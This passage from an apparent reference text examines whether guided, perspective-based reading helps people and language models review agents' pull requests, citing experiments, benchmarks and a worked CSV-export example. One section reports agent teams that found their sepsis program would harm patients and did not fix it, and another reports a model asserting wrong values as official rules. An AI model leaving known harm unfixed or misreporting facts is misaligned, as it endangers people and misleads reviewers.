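A scenario that doesn't target every defect can still be worth using, because its readers also find defects it doesn't target. In an appendix to the Bosch study, Laitenberger and colleagues give a simple probability model that helps estimate how much a mismatch between scenarios and defects matters.

A checklist reader finds any given defect with probability P. A reader with a perspective has a higher probability, H, of finding defects that the perspective targets, and a lower probability, L, of finding defects that the other perspective targets. Two checklist readers miss a defect only if both miss it, so they find it with probability 1 − (1 − P)², or 2P − P². By the same reasoning, two readers with different perspectives find a defect with probability H + L − HL.

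With P = 0.5, two checklist readers find 75% of the defects. With H = 0.8 and L = 0.46, two readers with different perspectives find 89%. The chance that both find a given defect is then 37%, compared with 25% for the checklist readers, so perspectives can work better than a checklist even when the readers overlap more. With H = 0.6 and L = 0.1, the overlap falls to 6%, but the readers find only 64% of the defects. Laitenberger and colleagues conclude that reducing overlap isn't what makes perspectives effective. The large overlap between roles in the Lund experiment is therefore less of a problem for perspective-based reading than it might appear.

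The model assumes that the two perspectives between them target every defect. For agents' pull requests, that is doubtful. The following extension, which is this reference's own and not part of the Bosch study, drops this assumption. Let u be the share of defects that neither perspective targets. Each reader finds these with probability L, so the pair finds them with probability 1 − (1 − L)². The detection rate for the pair is then:

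(1 − u)(H + L − HL) + u(1 − (1 − L)²)

The checklist readers still find 2P − P² of all defects. Setting the two rates equal gives the value of u at which perspectives lose their advantage. The table shows this value for P = 0.5, H = 0.8 and three values of L. The first two values of L come from the simulations by Laitenberger and colleagues, and the third equals P.

| | L = 0.12 | L = 0.46 | L = 0.50 |
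|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted defects found by two perspectives | 82.4% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Untargeted defects found by two perspectives | 22.6% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| All defects found if u is 30% | 64.4% | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| Value of u at which the advantage disappears | 12% | 77% | 100% |

If readers assigned a perspective miss most defects outside it, even a small mismatch between the scenarios and the defects agents make means a checklist works better. Scenarios can match agents' code poorly and still work better than a checklist if those readers find other defects nearly as often as checklist readers do.

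The best evidence on L comes from the Maryland experiment, where scenario readers did about as well as the other readers on untargeted defects. That suggests L is close to P, as in the last column. But the participants were students who had to read a whole requirements document. In a pull request, a reader who works through the changed functions may never open the file from which the agent deleted a test, and would then almost certainly miss the deletion. L could therefore be high for some defects and close to zero for others.

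H is also uncertain. In the replication at Bari, scenario readers were no better than others even at finding the defects their scenarios targeted. If H is no higher than P, perspectives offer no advantage even for those defects.

Nobody has measured u for agents' pull requests, and its value depends on what a team counts as a defect. A team that cares only about whether the code works might have a u of a few percent, mostly from damage outside the changed module. If a team also counts duplicated code, weak tests and departures from convention, u could easily exceed 12%, and it might exceed 50% if agents' code resembles the human code that Votta described. A u of 77% seems less likely, but not impossible for recent models if functional faults have become rarer than quality problems.

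Like the original model, the extension assumes that readers succeed or fail independently, but real readers share blind spots. If neither reader in a pair knows that the operators dislike repeated alarms, the second adds little, whether they use perspectives or a checklist. The values of P and H are also only illustrative. With P = 0.5, a pair of checklist readers would find 75% of defects, close to the top of the range of averages at Bosch.

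The extension also favors checklists by assuming that they work as well for agents' defects as for any others. The Bosch checklist covers data use, calculations, comparisons, control flow, interfaces and memory, but it doesn't direct reviewers to deleted tests or duplicated functions either. If a checklist reader's chance of finding an untargeted defect is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and L = 0.12, perspectives keep their advantage until u reaches about 21%. If that chance is no higher than L, perspectives never fall behind.

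These figures are for two readers, but many pull requests have at most one. If each perspective targets half of the defects and u is zero, a single reader using one perspective would find 63% of the defects when L = 0.46, but only 46% when L = 0.12. A single checklist reader would find 50%. A lone reviewer therefore depends even more on noticing defects that the scenario doesn't target.

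## Whether guided reading helps people review diffs

The scenarios worked well at Bosch for pairs of developers who had a complete module, a specification and no time limit. A pull request more often goes to a single reviewer, who reads a diff in a web-based tool and has other work waiting. Few experiments reproduce these conditions. Davila and Nunes found that most proposals for supporting modern code review had been evaluated offline, without human reviewers. None of the experiments below gave participants a Bosch-style scenario to use on a diff or used code written by agents. Most tested something simpler, such as a checklist or a different reading order.

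### Checklists for code changes

*Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing a step-by-step procedure. The researchers hired 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India and analysed the results of 67, most of whom had little or no experience of code review. Each developer looked for functional defects in three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. One group had no guidance, and another had an 18-item checklist beside the code. A third group had a guided version of the same checklist, which took them through the change one class and one method at a time, highlighted the relevant code, and made them tick off each item before continuing. Each defect had at least one relevant checklist item, which should have favoured both checklist groups.

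The table gives the average share of defects found and the average time.

| Change | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: 31 lines, 3 defects | 7.4% in 14 min | 13.6% in 13 min | 20.0% in 25 min |
| Large A: 490 lines, 9 defects | 8.6% in 15 min | 7.4% in 19 min | 5.9% in 28 min |
| Large B: 233 lines, 10 defects | 1.2% in 17 min | 4.0% in 17 min | 2.3% in 29 min |

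The median reviewer found no defects, whatever the change or kind of guidance. The guided checklist had a statistically significant advantage on the small change, but this disappeared when the researchers controlled for stress, hours already worked that day and time spent on the review. Controlling for time may be too strict, because a checklist could work by making people read for longer. The plain checklist helped on Large B, but only from about 0.1 defects found per person to 0.4. Its users also reported less mental effort on that change.

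Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suspect that the guided version was too rigid for large changes and that reviewers need some freedom to choose their own path. That is plausible, but only 15 people used the guided version, and the changes may have been too hard for this group. On Large A, the developers correctly answered an average of 1.45 of the four questions about the code. More than half had already worked for over eight hours that day. Telling people which method to look at next probably won't help much if they don't understand the change.

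Checklists could even lead reviewers to find fewer errors. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009), 20 students read code containing 18 seeded errors. Ad hoc readers found 46% of the errors on average and checklist readers found 33%. A t-test on the individual scores gives a p-value of about 0.005. The paper reported no significant difference between the techniques, but it compared only four simulated teams per technique. The ad hoc readers also spent longer on the code, 59 minutes compared with 42, so both groups found errors at about the same pace. Perhaps the students with a checklist stopped when they reached the end of it.

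The Bosch results compare the scenarios only with a checklist. If a checklist can make people read less thoroughly, the scenarios could have a smaller advantage over ordinary reading than over the checklist.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, separated the effect of giving reviewers a focus from the effect of giving them a list. Their 150 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The code had two security vulnerabilities. It wrote users' personal data to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break.

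Some participants received no special instructions. The rest were asked to look for security problems, and some of these also received one of two checklists. The longer checklist had 22 items, some of them irrelevant, while the shorter one had seven, all chosen to fit the change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the data leak | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
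| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 items | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 items | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction made a large difference, and neither checklist added a significant improvement. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Instructed reviewers found the vulnerabilities about four and a half times as often as reviewers without the instruction.

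Checklists didn't make up for missing knowledge. One participant who overlooked the weak algorithm explained, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". Focusing on security might also make reviewers miss ordinary bugs that they would otherwise have found, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does, since the researchers had tried to remove every other problem from the code.

The result suggests that much of the benefit of defect-based reading could come from giving each reader a target, which takes one sentence. But nobody in this experiment had to build anything, so it provides little evidence about the descriptions and test cases in the Bosch scenarios. Both vulnerabilities were also defects of commission. An instruction to look for security problems reminds developers of things they already know, such as unsafe algorithms. A reviewer of the alarm module who was told to look for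 missing behaviour would have much less to go on, and would still have to think of repeated alarms.

Reviewers can also change their focus by reading the tests before the production code. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, 2019) describes an experiment with 93 developers. Those who read the tests first found more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the production code, but fewer maintainability problems. This order could suit agents' pull requests if weak tests are the main worry, but it might make the review worse if duplicated code is the bigger problem.

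### Defects spread over several files

In object-oriented programs, the code for one piece of behaviour is often spread over several classes, which researchers call delocalisation. Suppose the alarm handler is in one class, and another class records when the operator last received each alarm. A reviewer has to know about both to see that the handler ignores repeated alarms. A diff makes this harder if the agent changed only the handler.

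Dunsmore, Roper and Wood's *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems* describes three studies of this problem with third-year computer science students, who mostly inspected code alone. The final comparison, reported in *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems*, covered three ways of reading. One used a checklist written for object-oriented code. In abstraction-driven reading, the inspector worked out a specification from the code, much as the Bosch code analyst did. In use-case reading, the inspector followed a use case through the program to see how the program's objects behaved at run time.

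The tailored checklist did best overall. This is a problem for the view that the reading techniques transfer, because the abstraction-driven technique is the one that most resembles the analyst's scenario. It doesn't directly contradict the Bosch result, since the Bosch study used a general checklist for C, professional developers and teams of two. A checklist aimed at the difficulties of a particular kind of code may be much harder for a reading technique to beat than a general one.

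Finding delocalised defects also takes a lot of working memory. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli's *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* reports an experiment with 50 participants in which people with greater working memory capacity were better at finding these defects. The link with other kinds of defect was weak. Writing down what each function does, as the Bosch analyst did, could reduce how much a reviewer has to remember. Scenarios might therefore help with changes that span several files, but this has not been tested.

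### Where attention falls in a diff

Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. They found that files near the top received more comments, even after allowing for differences such as the number of added lines.

They then asked 106 developers to review a change with five files of similar length. The first and last files each had a defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for some of the developers. One defect was in a function that calculates discounts. According to the comment above it, customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement in a list of shipping rates, so the program applied the default rate on top of the British one.

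Developers had 64% lower odds of finding the discount error when its file came last rather than first. For example, if 60% found it in the first file, about 35% would find it in the last. File position made no difference to whether they found the missing "break". Some later papers describe the result as a 64% difference in how likely reviewers are to find bugs, which confuses odds with probabilities and leaves out the missing "break".

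The missing "break" is the only clear defect of omission in the experiments on code changes described here. Fregnan and colleagues call the discount error a missing check, but it is the same sort of boundary mistake as treating a severity of 3 as critical, so it counts as commission here. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues didn't report results for omissions separately. The missing "break" was also an easy omission to spot, because the neighbouring entries in the list showed what should have been there. To find the discount error, a reviewer had to compare the code with its comment. People may stop making such comparisons towards the end of a diff, but with only one defect of each kind, this is a guess.

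File order seems to have a smaller effect on bugs in real projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, traced files from 330,343 pull requests to see which ones later appeared in bug fixes. The share that did rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. The measure is crude, since more than half of all files end up in a bug fix, and a file's later bug need not come from the change under review. Pull request size had a clearer effect on comments. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten additional files lowered them by about 60%.

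Rahman, Codabux and Roy surveyed 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026). Only 10% thought alphabetical file order was the best, and 64% worried that it could make them miss bugs.

Apart from the questions it asks, a scenario could help here by setting the order in which reviewers read the code. Readers at Bosch started with functions that called no others and worked upwards, so their reading order followed the structure of the program. A team can get part of this benefit with less effort by having the author say where to start, or by asking two reviewers to start at opposite ends.

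### How experienced reviewers read

Professional code reviewers may already have their own version of guided reading. For *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud during 25 real reviews. Most had been recommended as excellent reviewers. The changes ranged from 2 to 34,520 lines.

The reviewers usually began by finding out what the change was for and how it fitted into the system. Then they read code, ran tests and followed the discussion in whatever order seemed useful. With complicated changes, they might review only part of the code or divide it up by difficulty. While reading, they compared the code with the solution they had expected and the one they considered ideal.

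A reviewer's expected solution serves as a reconstruction of requirements that nobody has written down. A reviewer who expects the alarm handler to check when it last sent a message will notice if that check is missing. Someone new to the system has no such expectation, so a scenario that makes them write one down first might help them more than an expert. It might also help an expert who doesn't know what the operators need. But the researchers didn't measure how many defects the ten reviewers missed, so the study describes what good reviewers do but doesn't show how well it works.

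### What reviewers want to see from an agent

Reviewers say they check agents' work in ways that resemble the Bosch tester's scenario. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| Response | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning through critical cases is sufficient evidence for approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
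| Would block approval if some uncertainty remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reasoning through critical cases is close to what the tester did at Bosch. The respondents also relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes and were more likely to reimplement part of any complicated logic. So the main activities in the scenarios might not seem strange to them, although they could still dislike following somebody else's instructions.

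Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. But in an experiment by Tang and colleagues with 28 participants, knowing that a language model had written the code led people to check it more and perform better in some respects. If complexity matters more than suspicion, a procedure that breaks up complex code should be more useful than reminding reviewers to distrust AI.

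In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which seems to draw on the same survey, respondents wanted changes to have a limited scope, a rationale based on the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, they were more likely to postpone or reject the change. A team would probably have to meet most of these conditions before reviewers would be willing to spend an hour on guided reading.

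### How long careful reading takes

The Bosch experiment gives a rough estimate of how long guided reading takes. Scenario readers covered about 200 to 360 lines an hour, based on the average module length in each run divided by the average time they spent. At that rate, one person would need five and a half to ten hours to read a 2,000-line diff. Under Fagan's limit of two hours per session, that means three to five sessions, and a second reader would double the total reading time.

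Dunsmore and colleagues planned their studies around an even slower rate of careful reading, 100 lines an hour, which they considered comparable to published industrial rates. The developers who reviewed changes to jEdit worked much faster.

| Readers | Lines an hour | Time for 2,000 lines | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch, scenarios | 200–360 | 5.6–10 hours | 58–78% by pairs, with either technique |
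| Akinola and Osofisan, checklist | 223 | 9 hours | 33% |
| Akinola and Osofisan, ad hoc | 158 | 12.6 hours | 46% |
| Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, Large A | 1,510 | 1.3 hours | 7.5% |
| Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, Large B | 710 | 2.8 hours | 2.4% |

The fast readers found very little, but they were also inexperienced, often tired and unfamiliar with the code, so speed may not be the main reason. In that experiment, reviewers who spent longer on Large A found more defects, but only about half a defect more per person for an extra half hour.

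Review time isn't proportional to the size of a diff. At the Bosch rate, the 31-line change to jEdit would have taken five to nine minutes, but developers spent 16 on average. Some of that time presumably went on working out what the code was for, which reviewers have to do for a change of any size. A 2,000-line diff, on the other hand, may contain long stretches of repetitive or generated code that nobody needs to simulate by hand.

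Most ag
ent-written pull requests are far smaller than 2,000 lines. Those in *More Code, Less Reuse* added about 24 lines on average, which would take four to seven minutes to review at the Bosch rate. Reviewing 200 of them would take between 13 and 24 hours at that rate, and more than 50 hours at 16 minutes each. Reviewers may also have to revisit them, since *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

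Scenarios account for little of this time. At Bosch, scenario readers took at most about a quarter longer than checklist readers. Most of the time goes to having a person read all the code closely, with or without a procedure. Teams that have already stopped doing that won't start again because the procedure is somewhat better.

In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues sampled had no human review. If nobody would otherwise read a change, guided reading adds the full five and a half to ten hours. If someone would already spend an hour or two reading it, guided reading still adds several hours. Unreviewed changes later became less common, so people are looking at more of agents' work, but a recorded review may be only a quick approval.

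### Keeping guidance for risky changes

Supporters of guided reading can reply that a team could use scenarios only for changes where a mistake would be serious, and review the rest lightly or leave them to automated tools.

The benefit of using scenarios only on risky changes depends on how well the team can identify those changes. Suppose that a tenth of an agent's code contains half of its serious defects, and that scenarios raise the detection rate by 12 percentage points, around the middle of the range at Bosch. Using scenarios on that tenth would catch another 6% of all serious defects in a tenth of the reading time. Using them on a random tenth would catch only another 1.2%.

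In the pull requests examined for *Does Order Matter?*, files from very small changes appeared in later bug fixes more often than files from changes of about ten files, and so did files from very large changes. The differences could reflect the kinds of work that people do in small changes. Respondents to *Plausible Is Not Enough* treated a limited change as a reason for trust, but these results don't support approving small changes with less scrutiny.

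It seems more sensible to choose which changes get guided reading by how much harm a defect could do. The team at a telephone exchange knows before reading any code that a missed alarm is worse than a badly aligned menu, so it could require guided reading for every change to the alarm module. That policy would still miss some omissions. An agent might add a temperature sensor in a separate file and have it message the operator directly, bypassing the rule about repeated alarms. The diff wouldn't touch the alarm module, so nothing would mark the change as risky.

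There is also some evidence against using a rigid procedure on the most important changes, which are often complicated. The guided checklist did worst on the longest change to jEdit, while the ordinary checklist did best on the change with the most complex code. Reviewers found so few defects that this is a weak reason to reject step-by-step guidance, but it does favour letting them choose their own order, as experienced reviewers already do.

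A team can also be selective within a pull request. If 300 lines of a 2,000-line diff deal with alarms, a reviewer could describe and test those 300 in 50 to 90 minutes. For the other 1,700, adding a sentence about what would do the most damage takes almost no time, and the security experiment suggests it could help substantially. The reviewer would still need to know enough about the system to recognise the damage.

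## Whether language models can read from assigned perspectives

Guided reading costs far less when a language model does it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had agents review 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects. The best agent took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per pull request. At that price, a team could have a model read a change three times, as an analyst, a tester and a maintainer, for less than $10. The team also wouldn't have to persuade developers to follow the reading procedures.

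The extra readings are worth having only if they find different defects. The analyst and the tester at Bosch were different people who had different experience as well as different instructions. One model given three prompts has the same blind spots each time, and telling it to think like a tester may change its tone more than the defects it finds. Even among people, Regnell and colleagues found no clear difference between roles. Monperrus proposes running several agents, possibly on different models, and requiring them to agree before a change is merged. He concedes, however, that models from one family may miss the same flaws when reviewing code as when writing it.

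### What code review benchmarks measure

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, CRBugBench, from bugs that people had confirmed. A human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge in half of the tasks, and it was found later in the rest. The agent gets the repository, the change and its description, with no hint that there is a bug, and ranks its findings by severity. Three models then judge whether any of the top five findings matches the known bug.

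Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%, so models released since Opus 5 may well do better. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from two private repositories at a large company, where 23% of the bugs were visible in the diff alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects.

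These scores are detection rates, so a false alarm lowers an agent's score only if it pushes the right answer out of the top five. Opus 5 reported about six findings per pull request, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many of the other findings were correct. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) do count false alarms, classifying each comment as a hit on the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise. Agents that rechecked their reviews for missed bugs produced more noise than agents that reviewed the change once.

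Neither benchmark can include a bug that nobody ever noticed. If the operators had never complained about repeated alarms, the alarm module would not be in the collection.

### Assigned directions compared with repeated reviews

Reviews from three assigned roles are fairly compared with three ordinary reviews, which would cost the same. Yang and colleagues nearly make this comparison. They tried several ways of spending more on a review by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the version most like perspective-based reading, a coordinating agent chose different directions to explore and assigned them to sub-agents.

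| Method | Bugs caught before merge | Bugs found later | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| One review, with a prompt asking for more findings | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |
| One review, refined by a second agent | 67.1% | 52.0% | $3.62 |
| Three reviews by the same model, merged | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Five reviews by the same model, merged | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
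| Three reviews by different models, merged | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| Sub-agents with separate directions | 61.9% | 55.0% | $6.44 |

The sub-agents cost about as much as three ordinary reviews. They found six percentage points fewer of the bugs caught before the merge and slightly more of the later ones. One agent with a prompt asking for more findings did better on average than either, at a quarter of the price. (The same prompt made almost no difference to Opus 5, which lists more findings anyway.)

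This counts only weakly against scenarios. The coordinator made up its directions for each change, whereas a scenario gives the reader a fixed procedure.

Repeating the review didn't help much either. If three reviews each had an independent 65.6% chance of finding a bug, together they would find 96% of the bugs. The actual reviews found 68%. Merging the lists may have lost some bugs, but the main reason is probably that the same bugs are hard to find every time. Three different models did no better than three runs of one model.

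Researchers have found similar duplication in other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the errors of nine model judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judging software packages were equivalent to 1.6. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

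Two reviewers find fewer defects together if they tend to miss the same ones. In the probability model from the Bosch study, two reviewers who each find half of the defects find 75% together if their misses are independent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.39, the average between pairs of judges on the panel of nine, they would find about 65%.

*Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* (2026) reports that app-testing agents with different personas together found substantially more distinct bugs than nine runs of an agent without a persona. But app testers with different habits reach different screens, while agents reviewing code usually open the right file already. On CRBugBench, they opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug itself in 56.2%. They seem to need more help understanding what the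 code does than deciding where to look.

Detailed instructions may provide some of that help. In *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025), models detected bugs much better when the prompt included a rule describing the kind of bug or an example of its fix. Without an instruction to analyse the code line by line and show their reasoning, three of the smaller models dropped to about the level of guessing. Such a rule resembles a defect-based scenario, but someone has to know in advance which kind of bug to describe.

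Models could also follow the tester's scenario more literally than people did. The testers at Bosch simulated their test cases mentally, but an agent can run them. Agents on CRBugBench spent only 8% of their turns running code. In one task, Opus 5 ran part of a video downloader on archived web pages and found that the code extracted an ID from only two of the nine pages. Yang and colleagues cite this as a bug that other models missed. A scenario that requires such tests seems more promising than one that merely calls the model a tester, but none of these experiments compared the two.

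### False alarms

Each additional reader can raise false alarms as well as find defects. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared 18 agents, each responsible for one aspect of quality such as security or naming, with a single prompt covering all 18 aspects. Model judges rated 48.6% of the agents' reviews as fully accurate, compared with 55.8% of the single prompt's. The 18 agents processed 29 times as much text as the single prompt.

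In the same study's second pair of systems, the specialised agents were fully accurate more often than the single agent (74.9% against 63.6%), but a fifth of their reviews asked for no change to the code, compared with 2% of the single agent's. All four systems used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards. The researchers didn't count distinct defects or run the single prompt 18 times, so the study can't show whether assigning roles works better than repeating one prompt.

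Specialised agents can review code without producing a lot of noise. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes a system at Ericsson with four agents, each covering one aspect of quality. Developers rated 96% of its 206 findings correct and considered 69% of the correct ones important enough to fix. This good result could owe more to the model or the instructions than to the division into roles.

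Repeating the same review lets a team check which findings recur, an advantage that assigning different roles lacks. The security company Snyk ran identical scans five times for *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026). Of the known vulnerabilities that a model found, 85% turned up in every scan. Nearly half of the reports that matched no known vulnerability appeared only once. A developer would have reason to doubt these, though they weren't necessarily wrong, since the list of known vulnerabilities came from Snyk's own scanner. If a tester and an analyst read the same change, a defect that only the tester was likely to find will also appear once, and discarding it for lack of agreement would defeat the purpose of assigning roles.

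Some false alarms also persist when a model repeats a review. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which examines models' verdicts on short functions, a second review reversed only 28 of 167 mistaken rejections. The models wrongly rejected more functions when they had to supply an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. If a tenth of the functions were defective, between 35% and 59% of rejections under the fullest prompt would be of correct code, depending on how the researchers labelled the functions. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports the same tendency to overcorrect. A scenario also asks for a lot of explanation, so it could increase false alarms too.

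False alarms do more damage if the reviewing model can act on them. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models review and rewrite solutions to 116 programming problems without running them. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's work, it repaired 3 solutions and broke 13. With the roles reversed, Claude repaired 26 and broke 5. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it repaired 21 and broke 6. A second model is therefore not necessarily a better reviewer than the one that wrote the code, and the reviewer's ability may matter more than its independence.

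### Responsibility for the whole change

Dividing work into assigned duties can leave some of it uncovered. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the data provided. In the standard team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's.

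Agents in teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, and when they discovered that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it. Across the models, differences in testing, discovery and attempted fixes accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help either.

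Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, usually helped. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with written safety requirements.

This supports giving one reader a clear duty, but not dividing a review into narrow duties. Each coder was responsible for one module from the start, and the failures arose between modules. The lead was useful because it was responsible for the whole system. In a review, the equivalent would be a reader who checks the entire change against its purpose, in addition to any analyst or tester. Similarly, Parnas and Weiss had a few people review the whole A-7E design.

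The comparison with code review is loose because the agents were building programs and choosing between conflicting goals, not searching for known defects. All the agents were Claude models. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gap was smaller and diffused responsibility explained it less well.

### Rules missing from the prompt and the diff

A model responsible for the whole change still has to know what the change should do. If it sees only the diff and the prompt "notify the operator of critical alarms", it may bring up repeated alarms, since many alarm systems suppress them, but it would be guessing what these operators want.

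In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) tested how well such guesses work. Four reviewing systems each examined five functions five times, without a specification. Each function had a planted bug that broke a convention of a specialised field. In 19 of the 20 combinations of system and function, the system found the bug either every time or never, so repeating the review rarely helped.

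The choice of system mattered for three of the bugs. Only Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, had trouble with two of them, missing one in all five runs and the other in three. The third bug was a function that swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught it in all five runs, while the other three systems never did. Claude's output asserted that the swapped values were the official rule. No system ever caught a violation of a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Five planted bugs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but assigning a role would presumably not have supplied the missing rule.

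An earlier round of the experiment accidentally showed the value of a reference document. Comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude could check the code against them. After Zietsman replaced the comments with neutral ones, Claude missed one of the five bugs in every run.

Code comments and pull request descriptions can also mislead a model. In one CRBugBench task, every model accepted a faulty condition because both described behaviour that the code didn't implement. The Bosch analyst's procedure of describing the code first and comparing afterwards might prevent this if the model follows that order.

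People seem more inclined than agents to ask what a change is for. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* covers 278,790 conversations from 300 projects, up to November 2025. About 23% of human comments on agents' code included a question, compared with about 2% of agents' comments. Agents nearly always named a weakness and proposed a fix. Only 928 of the conversations began with an agent reviewing an agent's code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own code.

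Developers adopted 16.6% of agents' suggested edits and 56.5% of people's, across human-written and agent-written code together. In a sample of agents' suggestions that developers had not adopted, 28.7% were incorrect, but in another 24% of cases the developer had fixed the problem differently.

People and models find partly different bugs. Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Opus 5 would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in CRBugBench. They credit humans with every bug found before the merge and none found later, so the figure doesn't measure people working with a model. In their data, people were better at catching maintainability problems and agents at catching severe bugs.

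Reading with a model's help may work less well than having the person and the model review separately and combining their findings. Kamalı and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI assistance increased the number of minor problems reviewers found but not the number of serious ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that using a language model worsened people's inspection of requirements. It may therefore be better for a person to write down what the change should do before seeing the model's comments. The model could then add its guesses as questions for someone who knows the operators, such as whether a repeated alarm should produce a second message.

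## Rewriting the scenarios for an agent's pull request: a worked example

A team that takes the rewriting position has to write new scenarios, and the Bosch study includes a method for doing so. Laitenberger and colleagues give five steps:

1. Identify the documents that contain information about the product.
2. Identify the people with an interest in it.
3. Decide what information each of them needs and how to extract it.
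4. Write the introduction and instructions.
5. Write the questions.

The steps come from work on object-oriented designs. In *Generalizing Perspective-based Inspection to handle Object-Oriented Development Artifacts*, Laitenberger and Atkinson illustrate them with a shop's checkout system. Their tester's scenario, for example, reveals that an algorithm doesn't cover customers whose credit is less than the bill.

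### The pull request

The fictional pull request below illustrates the five steps. It isn't evidence that the resulting scenarios work, because someone who makes up both the defects and the questions can make them match.

A company's web application has a reports page with a sales report and a stock report. Users choose a period and can download either report as a PDF. The code has a separate PDF function for each report. A developer gives a coding agent the prompt "add CSV export to the reports page, like the PDF export". (A CSV file is a plain-text table that spreadsheets and many other programs can open.) The agent opens a pull request of about 300 lines with the description "Adds CSV export to the reports page, matching the PDF export". All the tests pass.

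The change has eight defects. The first six are omissions and the last two are commissions.

1. The CSV export doesn't check whether the user has permission to export reports.
2. It makes no entry in the audit log, where the company records who downloaded what.
3. It has no handling for an empty report. The code takes the column headings from the first row of data, so it crashes when there are no rows.
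4. Only the sales report has a CSV button.
5. No test examines a real CSV file. The new tests replace the function that writes the file with a mock, a stand-in that returns a fixed answer, and check only that the program called it.
6. The file has no customer numbers. The finance team wants to load it into an accounting program that identifies customers by number, but nobody has written this down.
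7. The file leaves out sales from the last day of the chosen period.
8. The agent wrote a new function to collect the sales data, although the PDF export already had one.

### Finding the documents

Laitenberger and Atkinson decide what to inspect before they look for documents. They distinguish a piece of software from its descriptions, such as diagrams and code, and organise the inspection around the software. In their example, readers inspect the operation that handles the result of a credit card check, using five descriptions of it.

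On the same principle, someone reviewing the agent's work should inspect the CSV export, not the diff, which is only one description of it.

A set development process determines which documents should exist. For an agent's pull request, the scenario writer often has to look for substitutes for them. The PDF export is the most useful substitute here because the prompt names it as the model to follow.

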